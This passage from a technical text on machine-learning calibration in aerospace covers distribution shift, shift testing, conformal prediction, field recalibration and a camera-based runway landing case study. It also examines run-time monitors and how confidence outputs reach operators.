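The advisor looks perfectly calibrated overall, but in descent its advisories at the 90% level are wrong 37 times in 100 instead of 10. Slight underconfidence in cruise offsets these errors in the overall figure. Relabelling the 90% level would not help, because the label already matches the overall accuracy. If the airline moved the aircraft to shorter routes and descent produced 30% of the advisories, accuracy at the 90% level would drop to 84%, although neither the advisor nor the faults had changed.

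### Types of shift

The move to shorter routes is an example of covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each fault given a set of readings stays the same. A model that gave the exact probability for every input would stay calibrated. Real models are calibrated only on average, so a new mix can expose errors that used to cancel. Some inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data.

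If only the mix changes, engineers can predict the effect from the test they already have. Weighting each descent case by 3 and each cruise case by 0.78 gives the 84% above. Moreo describes recalibration methods that use such weights. Engineers can estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish operational inputs from development inputs. Weighting can't help with conditions missing from the test data, and the prediction here depends heavily on 100 descent cases.

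In label shift, faults become more or less common but each fault still produces the same kinds of readings. The correction is then a matter of arithmetic:

corrected odds = displayed odds × (odds of a fault in service / odds of a fault in the calibration data)

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this adjustment for medical classifiers. Basora and colleagues' launcher valve detector shows how large it can be. Faults made up 75% of the data used to calibrate the detector, but only about 15% of the final test data. A calibrated score of 90% should therefore become 35% on the test data. If one sample in a thousand were faulty, which is probably still too many for a real engine, it should be 0.3%.

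After isotonic regression, the detector's ECE (with five bins) rose from 0.008 on the development test set to 0.403 on the final test set. The ECE of a separate fault-type classifier rose only from 0.007 to 0.017, which makes sense because the three fault types remained equally common among the faulty samples.

Besides having a different fault frequency, the final test set contained only healthy examples of one long type of valve movement. The false alarm rate on healthy valves doubled from 3% to 6%, which Basora and colleagues tentatively attribute to the new fault frequency. A change in fault frequency alone can't cause this increase, because the false alarm rate is calculated only from healthy cases. The cause may be the different mix of movements, or chance, since the 3% figure is based on only two false alarms.

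Engineers who don't know the new fault frequency can try to estimate it from unlabelled outputs. The expectation–maximisation method that Moreo describes adjusts every output to a guessed frequency, takes the average of the adjusted outputs as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles. It assumes that the outputs were originally calibrated and that each fault still looks the same. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem tried the method on a commercial text classifier in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), using test sets resampled to change the class frequencies. The method cut ECE by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two data sets where the classifier was worst calibrated, and had no significant effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled data reduced the error much further, even though those data had the original frequencies. For rare engine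 faults, maintenance records are probably a better source of frequencies than the advisor's outputs.

The relation between readings and faults can also change, which is called concept drift. A pattern of current and position readings might mean a worn valve nine times out of ten. After a supplier changes the position sensor, the same pattern might mean a sensor fault half the time, but the advisor would still show "valve fault, 90%". Both corrections above would fail, and a check on the inputs can miss the change because the readings may look the same as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), for example, states that its method assumes no concept drift.

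Labelled cases from the new conditions allow a partial check of whether only the fault frequency has changed, which is called pure label shift. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that pure label shift leaves AUC unchanged. If AUC changes by more than sampling noise, something other than the fault frequency has changed. An unchanged AUC doesn't prove that nothing else has changed.

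### How to run a shift test

The steps for the fault advisor could be:

1. Divide the operational design domain (ODD) into regions, such as flight phases, temperature ranges and sensor ages, and set a minimum number of cases for each.
2. Keep some whole engines, aircraft or sites out of both the training set and the correction set.
3. Resample the test cases to simulate other fault frequencies and other mixes of regions.
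4. Add sensor faults and weather effects at several strengths, up to the limits of the ODD.
5. Report every region's stated and observed error rates, and judge the advisor by the worst region.
6. Continue past the boundary of the ODD and record what happens to confidence.

Engineers have to choose the regions before they see the results, or they can draw boundaries that hide a bad region by mixing in good cases. They also have to allow for the worst region looking bad by chance. If a perfectly calibrated advisor gave 50 diagnoses at 90% confidence in each of 20 regions, it would average five errors per region but typically make about nine in its worst. A poor result in a small region is therefore a reason to collect new cases there. If the new cases confirm it, a good overall average doesn't make the advisor's confidence reliable in that region.

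Testers need to hold out whole engines because a random split of firings puts every engine in both the training and test sets. The test then measures only how the advisor performs on engines it was trained on. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) addresses the harder case of applying a model trained on one turbine to others that run under different regimes. The number of held-out engines also limits the evidence, since two hundred firings from each of five engines are still a sample of only five engines.

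Engineers can hold out a type of operation in the same way. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues trained neural networks to replace a slow physics simulation of the system that keeps oxygen levels low in aircraft fuel tanks. Certifying such a system involves simulating more than 10,000 flights. Their data set had 12,000, including maintenance flights with unusual starting oxygen levels. When the team left the maintenance flights out of training, an ensemble's predictions varied far more for them than for normal flights, so the spread was a useful warning. The paper does not separately report whether the intervals contained the true values on those flights, which a calibration test would need to establish.

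The study also compared three ways of producing 95% intervals. Ensembles were the most reliable but were sometimes overconfident. Their accuracy levelled off after only a few networks, but coverage did so only after about 23, so a team that chose the ensemble's size by accuracy would have used too few networks. Quantile regression, which trains models to predict the ends of the interval directly, gave wider intervals. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, gave inconsistent coverage.

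Simulated sensor faults and weather should enter the data where they would occur physically. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added cloud and noise to raw images before scaling the pixel values, because a deployed system has only the scaling constants from its training data. Adding the noise after scaling would miss the effect of applying those constants to noisy images. Each label must also be correct after the change. Lehmann and colleagues did not add artificial cloud in their image segmentation tests, because real cloud was already the target in one of those data sets. If engineers simulate a stuck position sensor in a test of the fault advisor, "sensor fault" becomes a correct diagnosis and the label has to change.

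The advisor need not be calibrated outside the operational design domain (ODD), and it cannot correctly identify a fault that isn't on its list. Engineers can still check that its confidence falls or that a run-time monitor rejects the case. These tests should begin just outside the ODD boundary. Basora and colleagues made artificial abnormal signals by adding large offsets to simulated ones, and their detector caught all of them. They warn that this result may be too optimistic, since real abnormal data could look more like normal data.

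### What stress tests have found

Ideally, a model's confidence would fall along with its accuracy when inputs are corrupted, leaving calibration unchanged (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large test of whether this happens. The researchers applied 16 kinds of image distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased.

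Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted images, but ECE rose considerably with stronger distortion. The temperature is set using clean data and stays fixed when the images change, such as when the lens fogs. Ensembles stayed better calibrated under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. When networks trained on handwritten digits received images from an entirely different data set, most methods still gave high confidence.

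Newer models can still become miscalibrated when conditions change. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into features for a small classifier, on satellite and aerial images. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and average ECE was below 0.04. With medium-strength cloud, average accuracy fell to 34% and all but one of the encoders had an ECE above 0.2. Almost every calibration error was towards overconfidence. Motion blur of the same strength did much less damage, and 13 of the 16 encoders kept an ECE below 0.2.

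The clean test was also almost useless for choosing an encoder. The rank correlation between calibration on clean images and calibration under medium cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The encoder that was best calibrated under cloud was only average under blur. Encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because the satellite-trained encoders' features changed less when the image deteriorated.

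Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles prevented the decline. The ensemble result seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, but they trained complete networks independently, whereas Lehmann and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of the same frozen encoder. If cloud distorts the encoder's output, all five classifiers receive the same distorted input. A supplier who offers an ensemble as protection against shift should therefore say which parts its members share. A third method, replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

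### From simulation to real operation

Most aerospace fault data come from simulators, so the shift from simulated to real data is hard to avoid. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues measured this shift for two vision models used by search-and-rescue robots. The test images came from a computer rendering of a disaster arena and a physical copy of the same arena.

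A model that classifies small patches of terrain had an ECE of 0.385 on simulated images and 0.403 on real ones. It is unclear from these data whether moving to real images made calibration worse. The increase is statistically significant if the patches are treated as independent, but the thousands of patches came from only 52 simulated and 72 real images. When the researchers resampled whole images, the interval for the change ran from −0.022 to 0.059. The model was badly overconfident in both settings, which matters more than the difference.

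The other model outlines objects and labels the pixels inside them. It labelled only 1% of the pixels in real images, compared with 6% in simulated ones. The few it labelled in real images were easy, and it got 98.5% of the scored ones right, so the drop in its ECE from 0.448 to 0.035 is misleading. A fault advisor that hides diagnoses below some confidence threshold could appear to improve in the same way, because it omits difficult cases. Its shift test should report the share of faults for which it displayed a diagnosis.

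Corrections fitted to simulated images worked for one model but not the other. On real images, isotonic regression reduced the terrain classifier's ECE from 0.403 to 0.071. For the other model, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.035 to 0.642. The temperature fitted to the simulated images was about 19, which made the model extremely underconfident on the real pixels it still labeled. Engineers need at least some real firings to test a correction learned from a simulator before an advisor flies with it.

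### Checking that the data match

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss flight software developer Daedalean, examines how to check for shift. Its example is a camera system that detects other aircraft. The safety assessment chapter starts from the condition that both the design data and the operational data must be independent samples from the same operational space. If that condition fails, test performance gives no guarantee of later performance.

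For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, engineers can test the condition with ordinary statistics. If 20% of approaches in service take place at night, a matching set of 500 test approaches should include about 100 at night, give or take 9. If it includes only 60, it almost certainly doesn't match.

Images are much harder to compare, because a 512 by 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. The usual solution is to reduce each image to a few numbers and compare those. CoDANN II suggests brightness, contrast and entropy (roughly, how much texture an image has), computed for the whole image or parts of it. If two sets of images come from the same distribution, their brightness values do too. A clear mismatch in brightness is evidence that the distributions differ, but matching brightness doesn't prove that they are the same.

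Testing one condition at a time can miss a change in how conditions combine. Suppose that half of all flights are low and half take place in winter, both in the test data and in service. Every low flight in the test data was in summer, but every low flight in service is in winter. Separate tests of altitude and season would both pass, although the system was never tested on a low winter flight. Testing the two together would reveal the problem, but engineers would have to think of combining them, and nobody can list everything that might differ between images.

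A second neural network, called an autoencoder, can learn which numbers to keep. It compresses each image and then tries to rebuild it, so engineers can measure how much information the compression loses. But the compressed numbers have no obvious meaning, and it is hard to say what distribution they should have. CoDANN II also warns against relying on automatic image adjustment, because a dark image brightened to a normal level may still contain less information than one taken in daylight.

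These checks will miss some cases, and CoDANN II asks engineers to quantify the probability that out-of-distribution data goes undetected. That probability limits the confidence a display can justify. Suppose 1 input in 100 lies outside the expected distribution and the check catches 90% of them. Then 1 input in 1,000 is out of distribution and goes undetected. If the advisor displays 99.9% confidence for every diagnosis and is wrong on all of these undetected inputs, those errors alone account for the entire 0.1% error rate that the display allows.

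According to the report's section on validating uncertainty, a network's learned estimate of its own uncertainty makes sense only for data like its training data. The section also says that calibration always needs careful analysis, but its formula for calibration has a flaw. It counts a prediction as correct only when the true class receives more than 50% confidence. With three candidate faults, a top answer at 40% could then never count as correct, although calibration requires 40% of such answers to be right. Defining a correct prediction as one whose top answer is the true class avoids this problem.

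CoDANN II also distinguishes isolated errors, which disappear in the next video frame, from runs of errors, which occur where training data were scarce. Software that combines successive frames usually assumes that their errors are uncorrelated. Runs of errors break this assumption, and agreement between frames then makes a wrong answer look more certain. CoDANN II therefore recommends the same remedy as in the descent example, which is to study average errors over parts of the operating space as well as the whole.

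### Conformal prediction under shift

The conformal guarantee also applies only to average coverage over one distribution of cases. In the earlier example, the lists of possible faults covered 97% of cases in steady burn and 77% in restarts, for an average of 95% when one case in ten was a restart. If restarts became three cases in ten, coverage would fall to 91%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each held-out case by how common such inputs are in service divided by how common they are in the held-out data. Here restarts would get a weight of 3 and steady-burn cases 0.78, and the threshold would rise until the lists covered 95% of the new mix. The method assumes covariate shift, accurate weights, and held-out data that include every condition met in service.

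*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives a bound for independent data that don't come from the same distribution. With a target of 1 − α and weights w_i that engineers choose in advance,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ_i w_i · TV_i

where TV_i, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the i-th held-out case's distribution and the new case's distribution give to any event. Engineers can improve the bound by giving less weight to data they expect to differ, such as firings of an older valve design. In the restart example the distance is 0.2, so with equal weights the bound promises only 55%, when the true coverage is 91%. In practice nobody knows the distance exactly, so the bound is more useful for understanding the risk than for setting a requirement.

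A simpler option for label shift is to compute a separate threshold for each fault from held-out cases of that fault. The lists then cover each fault at the target rate however common it becomes. This requires enough examples of every fault, and each fault must still look as it did in the held-out cases. Basora and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction may withstand shift better than conventional recalibration. That could be true of this per-fault version, but the standard version has no such protection.

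Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the target as outcomes arrive:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last list left out the true fault and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next lists longer. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so 19 successes cancel one miss. The method needs no assumption about how conditions change, but it controls only the long-run average, and someone has to supply the true answer after each case. A crew can't do that during an engine burn. Inspections between flights could, though a rocket engine may not have enough faults in its lifetime for the average to settle.

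Argüello Ron and colleagues tried these methods on their terrain classifier. Standard and weighted conformal prediction both listed all five classes every time, which guarantees coverage but gives the operator no information. This happened because the classifier was so confident that most held-out cases had practically the same score. The weights would have been doubtful anyway, because a simple classifier could distinguish simulated from real images almost perfectly, and weighting works badly when two sets barely overlap. The adaptive method achieved 95.7% coverage for a 95% target, listing an average of 4.2 of the five classes. At an 80% target, the average was 2.5. The experiment supplied the correct label after every patch, but a robot in a collapsed building would not have those labels.

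### Correcting confidence from field outcomes

Once an advisor is in service, inspections gradually reveal which of its diagnoses were right. *Operational Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to correct confidence using very few such results, without changing the network or its answers. The method needs the network's internal features for many unlabelled field cases and a small budget for labelling some of them.

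The method starts from the network's confidence and uses a Gaussian process to estimate how far off it is in each case. A wrong answer lowers the confidence for cases with similar features and hardly affects it for dissimilar ones. Two diagnoses with the same original confidence of 90% can therefore receive different corrected values, whereas temperature scaling would give them the same value when there are only two candidate faults. In the earlier example, a few inspected descent cases could lower confidence during descent without changing it during cruise. The Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, which helps to choose the cases most worth inspecting next.

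In some difficult tasks, the method reduced the number of wrong answers with confidence above 90% by 71% to 97%, using about a tenth of the labels that retraining would have needed to work at all. It lowered the confidence of these answers but did not correct them. Lowering every confidence to 50% would reduce the number to zero, so the result has to be read together with the Brier score, which the method aims to minimise. The method assumes that cases with similar features have similar errors, which may not hold for a new fault whose features resemble those of a familiar one.

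Service records are usually less reliable than experimental labels. Suppose the advisor gives 200 diagnoses at 80% confidence and is right 160 times. Mechanics confirm 120 of the correct diagnoses when they replace the part, but record only 10 of the 40 wrong ones, because a healthy part often goes back into service without a report. The log shows 120 correct out of 130, or 92%, and a correction based on it would make a calibrated advisor overconfident. Every method that learns from logged outcomes assumes that, among diagnoses with the same confidence, right and wrong ones are equally likely to be logged. If the field correction selects which cases to inspect, as Li and colleagues' does, the inspected cases aren't a random sample, so the retest needs a separate set chosen at random.

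Field data also accumulate slowly. A fleet with 20 confirmed faults a year would need about three years to collect the 59 error-free cases required for a 95% label, and the engines, sensors and routes may change again in that time.

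## A worked case from camera-based landing

A camera-based landing system works out an aircraft's position from how the runway looks. Software finds the runway in the image, locates its corners, and calculates where the camera must be to see them there. Such a system could help when jamming blocks satellite navigation or an airport has no radio landing aids. Several research groups, most of them with Airbus staff or funding, have published tests of parts of such a system. Together, these tests cover most of the steps described so far.

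### From corners to a position

The fullest example is *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025). Its neural network receives a 224-by-224-pixel image patch containing the runway. For each of the runway's four corners, it scores every cell of a coarse grid. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the cell positions is the estimated corner position. Because this average can fall between cells, the estimate can be accurate to less than a pixel.

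The network also outputs a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner, so its confidence output is eight error estimates per image. Verification must test whether the actual errors follow bell curves with these standard deviations.

The usual training loss for one coordinate with stated standard deviation σ is

½(error/σ)² + ln σ

The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a large σ. The average loss is lowest when σ equals the root-mean-square error. The paper's printed formula gives the logarithm twice the weight needed for this, which would make the best σ 29% too small. This may be a misprint, but the code is worth checking because the network was overconfident.

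The last step, which uses no machine learning, finds the position and attitude from which the runway's known corners would appear closest to the estimated ones, after dividing each discrepancy by its σ. Uncertain corners therefore count less, and an overconfident estimate of a corner has too much influence on the calculated position.

### Testing and correcting the uncertainties

The images came from LARD, an open data set that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) assembled for runway detection. Most of its images are synthetic, but some are hand-labelled frames from real landings. Valentin and colleagues trained on 10,093 images and validated on 1,261. Their three networks had average errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels. With a conventional output layer, the same networks had errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels.

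Valentin and colleagues tested calibration only for the network with the 0.80-pixel error. Its coverage curve was close to the diagonal, but the stated uncertainties were slightly too small. For safety-critical use, they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20%.

If errors are 1.2 times as large as stated, a nominal 95% interval extends only 1.63 actual standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, so it contains the true value 90% of the time and misses twice as often as stated. The effect grows at higher confidence levels. A 99.9% interval would miss about six times as often as stated, and an interval meant to miss once in 100,000 cases would miss about 23 times as often.

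The 20% figure is also provisional because the team chose it using the same validation images that showed the overconfidence. It still needs a retest on new images.

Those images should also show runways that the network wasn't trained on. The paper describes its validation images as a random part of LARD's training data, so many of them probably show runways that the network had already seen. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) avoided a random split because images of the same runway are too similar. After they removed images outside their operational design domain, they had 7,868 training images of only 27 runways. If calibration varies from runway to runway, 1,261 images from a set like this are much weaker evidence than 1,261 independent images would be.

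Finally, the study set no acceptance criterion, so "well calibrated" is a judgement based on reading a plot. An engineer could reasonably accept the same curve for a research prototype and reject it for an aircraft.

### Checking the corners against each other

The network's uncertainties are learned from familiar images, and it can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar ones. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a run-time monitor. They adapted it from satellite navigation, where a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals agree on one position. For the runway, the check works as follows:

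1. Fit the aircraft's position and attitude to the eight corner coordinates.
2. Calculate where the known corners should appear from the fitted position.
3. Divide each remaining discrepancy by its stated standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the image if the total is above a threshold.

The fit has six unknowns, three for position and three for attitude, so eight coordinates leave two degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent and as large as stated, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and its chance of exceeding t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of 9.2 would reject 1% of images that meet these conditions, and a threshold of 23 would reject one in 100,000.

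A misplaced corner tends to increase the total, so the test has to reject large totals. The paper's text does this, but its pseudo-code calculates the chi-squared probability density at the total and rejects the image if that density is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at zero and falls as the total grows, so an engineer who copied the pseudo-code would reject the best-fitting images and accept the worst. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the correct rule.

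The same reasoning settles a second contradiction, about whether overconfidence or underconfidence makes the check more sensitive. If errors are 1.2 times as large as stated, every squared term is 1.44 times too large, and the threshold meant to reject 1% of sound images rejects about 4%. Overconfidence therefore causes false alarms. If the stated standard deviations are instead 20% too large, the check rejects only 0.13% of sound images, and a fault has to be 20% larger to trigger it. Valentin and colleagues explain this correctly but then recommend slight underconfidence because they say it keeps the check more sensitive and causes more false alarms, which are the effects of overconfidence. Slight underconfidence may still be the safer error for the intervals, but it makes the check miss more faults.

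### The 184-metre test

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The team recreated this mistake for every validation image and recalculated the totals. The new totals were clearly separated from those for the unaltered images, so the monitor can detect this fault reliably.

The test covered only one kind of error, and that error was large. The total grows roughly with the square of the misplacement, so an error of 18 metres would add only about a hundredth as much as the one tested and could easily pass.

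Some corner errors go undetected however large they are, because the fit can account for them by changing the aircraft's estimated position or attitude. If all four corners shift sideways by the same number of pixels, a slightly different heading explains the shift almost perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault at all when they are perfectly correlated. Some correlation seems likely, since one network finds all four corners through the same lens and haze.

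Parallel runways are an even simpler case. If the network finds the corners of the left-hand runway but the software uses the coordinates of the right-hand one, and the two have the same dimensions, the fit is perfect and the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the runways. The original LARD images could not expose this fault because they cover only single-runway airports. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

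### How large an undetected error can be

Bruvik and colleagues calculate a bound, called a protection level, on the position error that could remain after an image has passed the check. One part of the bound covers ordinary noise, and the other covers the most damaging fault that the monitor could still miss with more than a permitted probability. If the protection level is larger than the error the approach can tolerate, the software marks the system as unavailable and the aircraft has to use other instruments.

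With four corners, the method can cover a fault in only one corner at a time. Two faulty corners have four wrong coordinates, and two degrees of freedom are too few to detect every combination of errors. The 184-metre mistake moved both far corners, so the monitor's success in that case is little evidence that it would catch other faults affecting two corners.

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long with corner errors of one pixel and an integrity risk of one in 100,000. At a distance of 2 km, the protection level along the approach path was more than 700 metres. The sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 metres. When another sensor supplied the aircraft's attitude, the level along the path fell below 140 metres, and the other two fell to about 2.5 and 6 metres. At 1 km, adding points along the runway edges, for a total of 20 instead of four, reduced the level along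 the path from over 400 metres to about 32 metres.

Protection levels are proportional to the stated standard deviations, so if the real errors are 20% larger than stated, a protection level of 700 metres should be 840. The calculation also assumes that each corner has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty. In satellite navigation, years of monitoring data support such figures, but nobody has measured this one for a runway network. Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require both a bound on the fault rate and a validated calibration.

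### Finding the runway first

The calibration test by Valentin and colleagues left out the step of finding the runway. Their software made each image patch by trying random crops until one contained the whole runway, which requires already knowing where the runway is. In flight, another network has to find it, and if that network's bounding box cuts off a corner of the runway, the next network cannot locate that corner properly.

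Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, tested this step with two detectors trained on LARD's synthetic images. The detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure, which requires the predicted box to overlap the true one sufficiently. When the box also had to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to about 1%.

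The team used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes. On held-out images, they measured how far the true runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box, then moved each side outwards by a high quantile of these distances. They aimed for 70% of boxes to contain the whole runway. Since a box fails if any side is too tight, they divided the permitted 30% failure rate equally among the four sides, which set a target of 92.5% for each.

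Each detector was tested in two versions, one that widened boxes by a fixed number of pixels and one that widened them in proportion to their size. Coverage ranged from 73.9% to 77.1%, with an average widening of 7 to 12 pixels per side. The score that requires full containment rose to between 53% and 57%.

Zouzou and colleagues attribute the extra coverage to the division among four sides, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If the sides failed independently, 0.925⁴, or 73.2%, of boxes would contain the runway. If they tended to fail together, the figure would be higher.

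A 70% target is enough to demonstrate the method but far too low for landing, because about a quarter of the boxes still cut off some of the runway. A 99.9% target would allow each side of the box to fail in only one case in 4,000, so the method would need at least 3,999 held-out images, ideally of different approaches. The boxes would also have to be larger, which would leave fewer pixels for the runway when the software shrinks the patch to a fixed size. A stricter guarantee at this step could therefore increase errors at the next one.

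### Uncertainties on real landing images

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) used more than a million real images from cameras on landing aircraft. The images cover approaches from about 6 km away to touchdown, by day and by night, at multiple airports. Satellite positioning with ground corrections provided the reference positions.

The team started with a network that already located runway corners and left it unchanged, so earlier tests of its accuracy remain valid. They trained extra layers to predict how large its errors would be and how horizontal and vertical errors vary together. They then used a separate 5% of the images to fit one scaling factor for each corner, and another 10% as the test set. The 20% correction lacked this separation between fitting and test data.

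On the test images, coverage was close to the stated levels for both distant and nearby runways. Discarding the most uncertain corners improved it further. The calibration measures include only images in which the network found approximately the right runway location, so they leave out complete misses, and the detection step needs a separate test.

A second experiment, on photographs of people, shows that correcting uncertainties with a single factor can make stated coverage less accurate. For one large network, stated and observed coverage initially differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Scaling the uncertainties brought their average size closer to that of the real errors but increased the coverage gap to 6.0 points. Most errors were small and a few were very large, so no bell curve fitted both. A distribution with heavier tails reduced the gap to 0.2 points. The bell curve fitted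 the runway data much better, but engineers should still check the whole coverage curve after a correction like the 20% widening.

Klushyn and colleagues found that the uncertainties were well calibrated in the image but less accurate for the aircraft's three-dimensional position. They attribute this to the position calculation, which treats the geometry as linear and the camera's mounting and lens parameters as exact. The linear approximation is poor when the runway is only a few pixels across. Better corner uncertainties would not fix either problem, so the position needs its own calibration test.

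Fog caused a worse failure. On an approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, the network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently increase. The training data did not represent such conditions, and a run-time monitor is meant to detect this kind of shift.

The landing system passes each position and its uncertainty to a filter that combines them with data from other sensors. The filter treats errors in different images as uncorrelated. Suppose any two of these errors have a correlation of 0.5 and a filter averages 30 frames. Its calculated uncertainty would be smaller than that of a single frame by a factor of 5.5, but the real error would shrink by a factor of only 1.4. The combined position would therefore be overconfident by a factor of nearly four, even though every single-frame uncertainty was calibrated.

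### Comparing run-time monitors

The corner check works only after the network has produced four corners. Dario and colleagues compared three monitors for the earlier step of finding the runway. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the approach region engineers designed the system for. The second measures four simple image properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects images with extreme values. The third compares the network's internal signals with those recorded during correct detections.

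The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. Without a monitor, the detector made an error in 20.2% of images. The last two columns below follow from the published figures.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
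| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

The three monitors complement each other, as Dario and colleagues emphasise, and together reject about half of the errors, but they also reject 39% of the correct results. An operator sees only the accepted results, and the error rate among those falls by just 2.5 percentage points. The first two monitors do little better than rejecting images at random. The third achieves most of the improvement alone and rejects far fewer correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

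The image-property monitor did much better on artificially damaged images. It rejected every image with medium or strong defocus blur, and nearly every image with even slight noise. But under medium distortion imitating frosted glass, the detector made errors in 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those images. A monitor's performance on one kind of damage is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform on another.

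The first monitor also has a design problem. It needs the aircraft's position, which the paper suggests could come from a GPS-like sensor. If the camera system is supposed to work when GPS does not, this monitor will be unavailable when it is needed, unless another source supplies the position.

Confidence outputs that were calibrated for all images may not be calibrated for the 59% that the monitor accepts, so engineers who add a monitor should repeat the calibration test on accepted results. Dario and colleagues measured only whether detections were right or wrong, so their results don't show whether calibration holds for the accepted images.

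### What remains untested

None of these studies reports calibration from a system running live in flight. Klushyn and colleagues come closest, but they used recorded images and counted images rather than landings. An airliner covers the last 6 km in about 90 seconds, so a million images would represent more than 10,000 landings at one frame per second, but only about 400 at 30 frames per second. The fault advisor needed 1,250 independent cases, so whether this data set is large enough for a similar claim could depend on the frame rate.

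Nobody has yet shown that the corner uncertainties stay calibrated at new airports. Klushyn and colleagues describe their split only in percentages of the data, and Valentin and colleagues split theirs at random, so their results don't test this. LARD 2.0 makes such a test possible. It has about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 airports, and Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half of the airports for testing. If calibration were acceptable at all 130 test airports, engineers could be 95% confident that it would be acceptable at at least about 98% of similar airports. The images show only good weather, so the test would not cover fog.

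No pilot saw any of these confidence outputs. The corner uncertainties go to other software, and a pilot would more plausibly see a guidance cue or a message that the system is unavailable. Verification would then need to establish how often the position error exceeds the permitted limit while the display shows the system as available. That rate depends on the detector, the corner network, the position calculation, the filter and the monitors, and none of the studies tested the whole chain.

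## Showing confidence to operators

Display software between a learned component and the crew can make a calibrated confidence output misleading. Suppose the fault advisor gives 1,000 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 900 of them are right. In 600 cases, a conventional alarm has already indicated the same fault, so the software hides the advisor's message as a duplicate.

| Diagnoses at 90% | Number | Right | Accuracy |
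|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden as duplicates | 600 | 588 | 98% |
| Shown to the crew | 400 | 312 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The crew expects 40 of the 400 diagnoses on its screen to be wrong, but 88 are. The component would pass a test on its own, because its output is calibrated over all 1,000 cases. The filter hid the duplicates, which were mostly easy cases, and left the crew with the hard ones. Crews can produce the same effect without a filter if they consult the advisor only when the other instruments leave them puzzled.

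### Between the component and the screen

Rounding to the nearest 5% turns 98% into 100%, which implies that the diagnosis cannot be wrong. Designers can prevent this by capping the displayed confidence at the highest level that the test data support.

When a display groups confidence scores into categories, the error rate in each category depends on the mix of scores. Suppose the display shows "high confidence" for calibrated scores of 80% and 95%. If 300 diagnoses score 80% and 600 score 95%, about 90 of the 900 will be wrong, or 10%. During engine restarts, when 300 score 80% and only 100 score 95%, about 16% will be wrong, even though the scores are still calibrated.

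Engineers may also smooth the confidence over time to stop the number flickering. With a ten-second average, if the score jumps from 20% to 90%, the display still shows 55% five seconds later, which is too low just when the crew has to react. Displaying the highest recent value instead makes the confidence too high. If a score varies randomly around a true probability of 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of ten independent readings averages nearly 88%.

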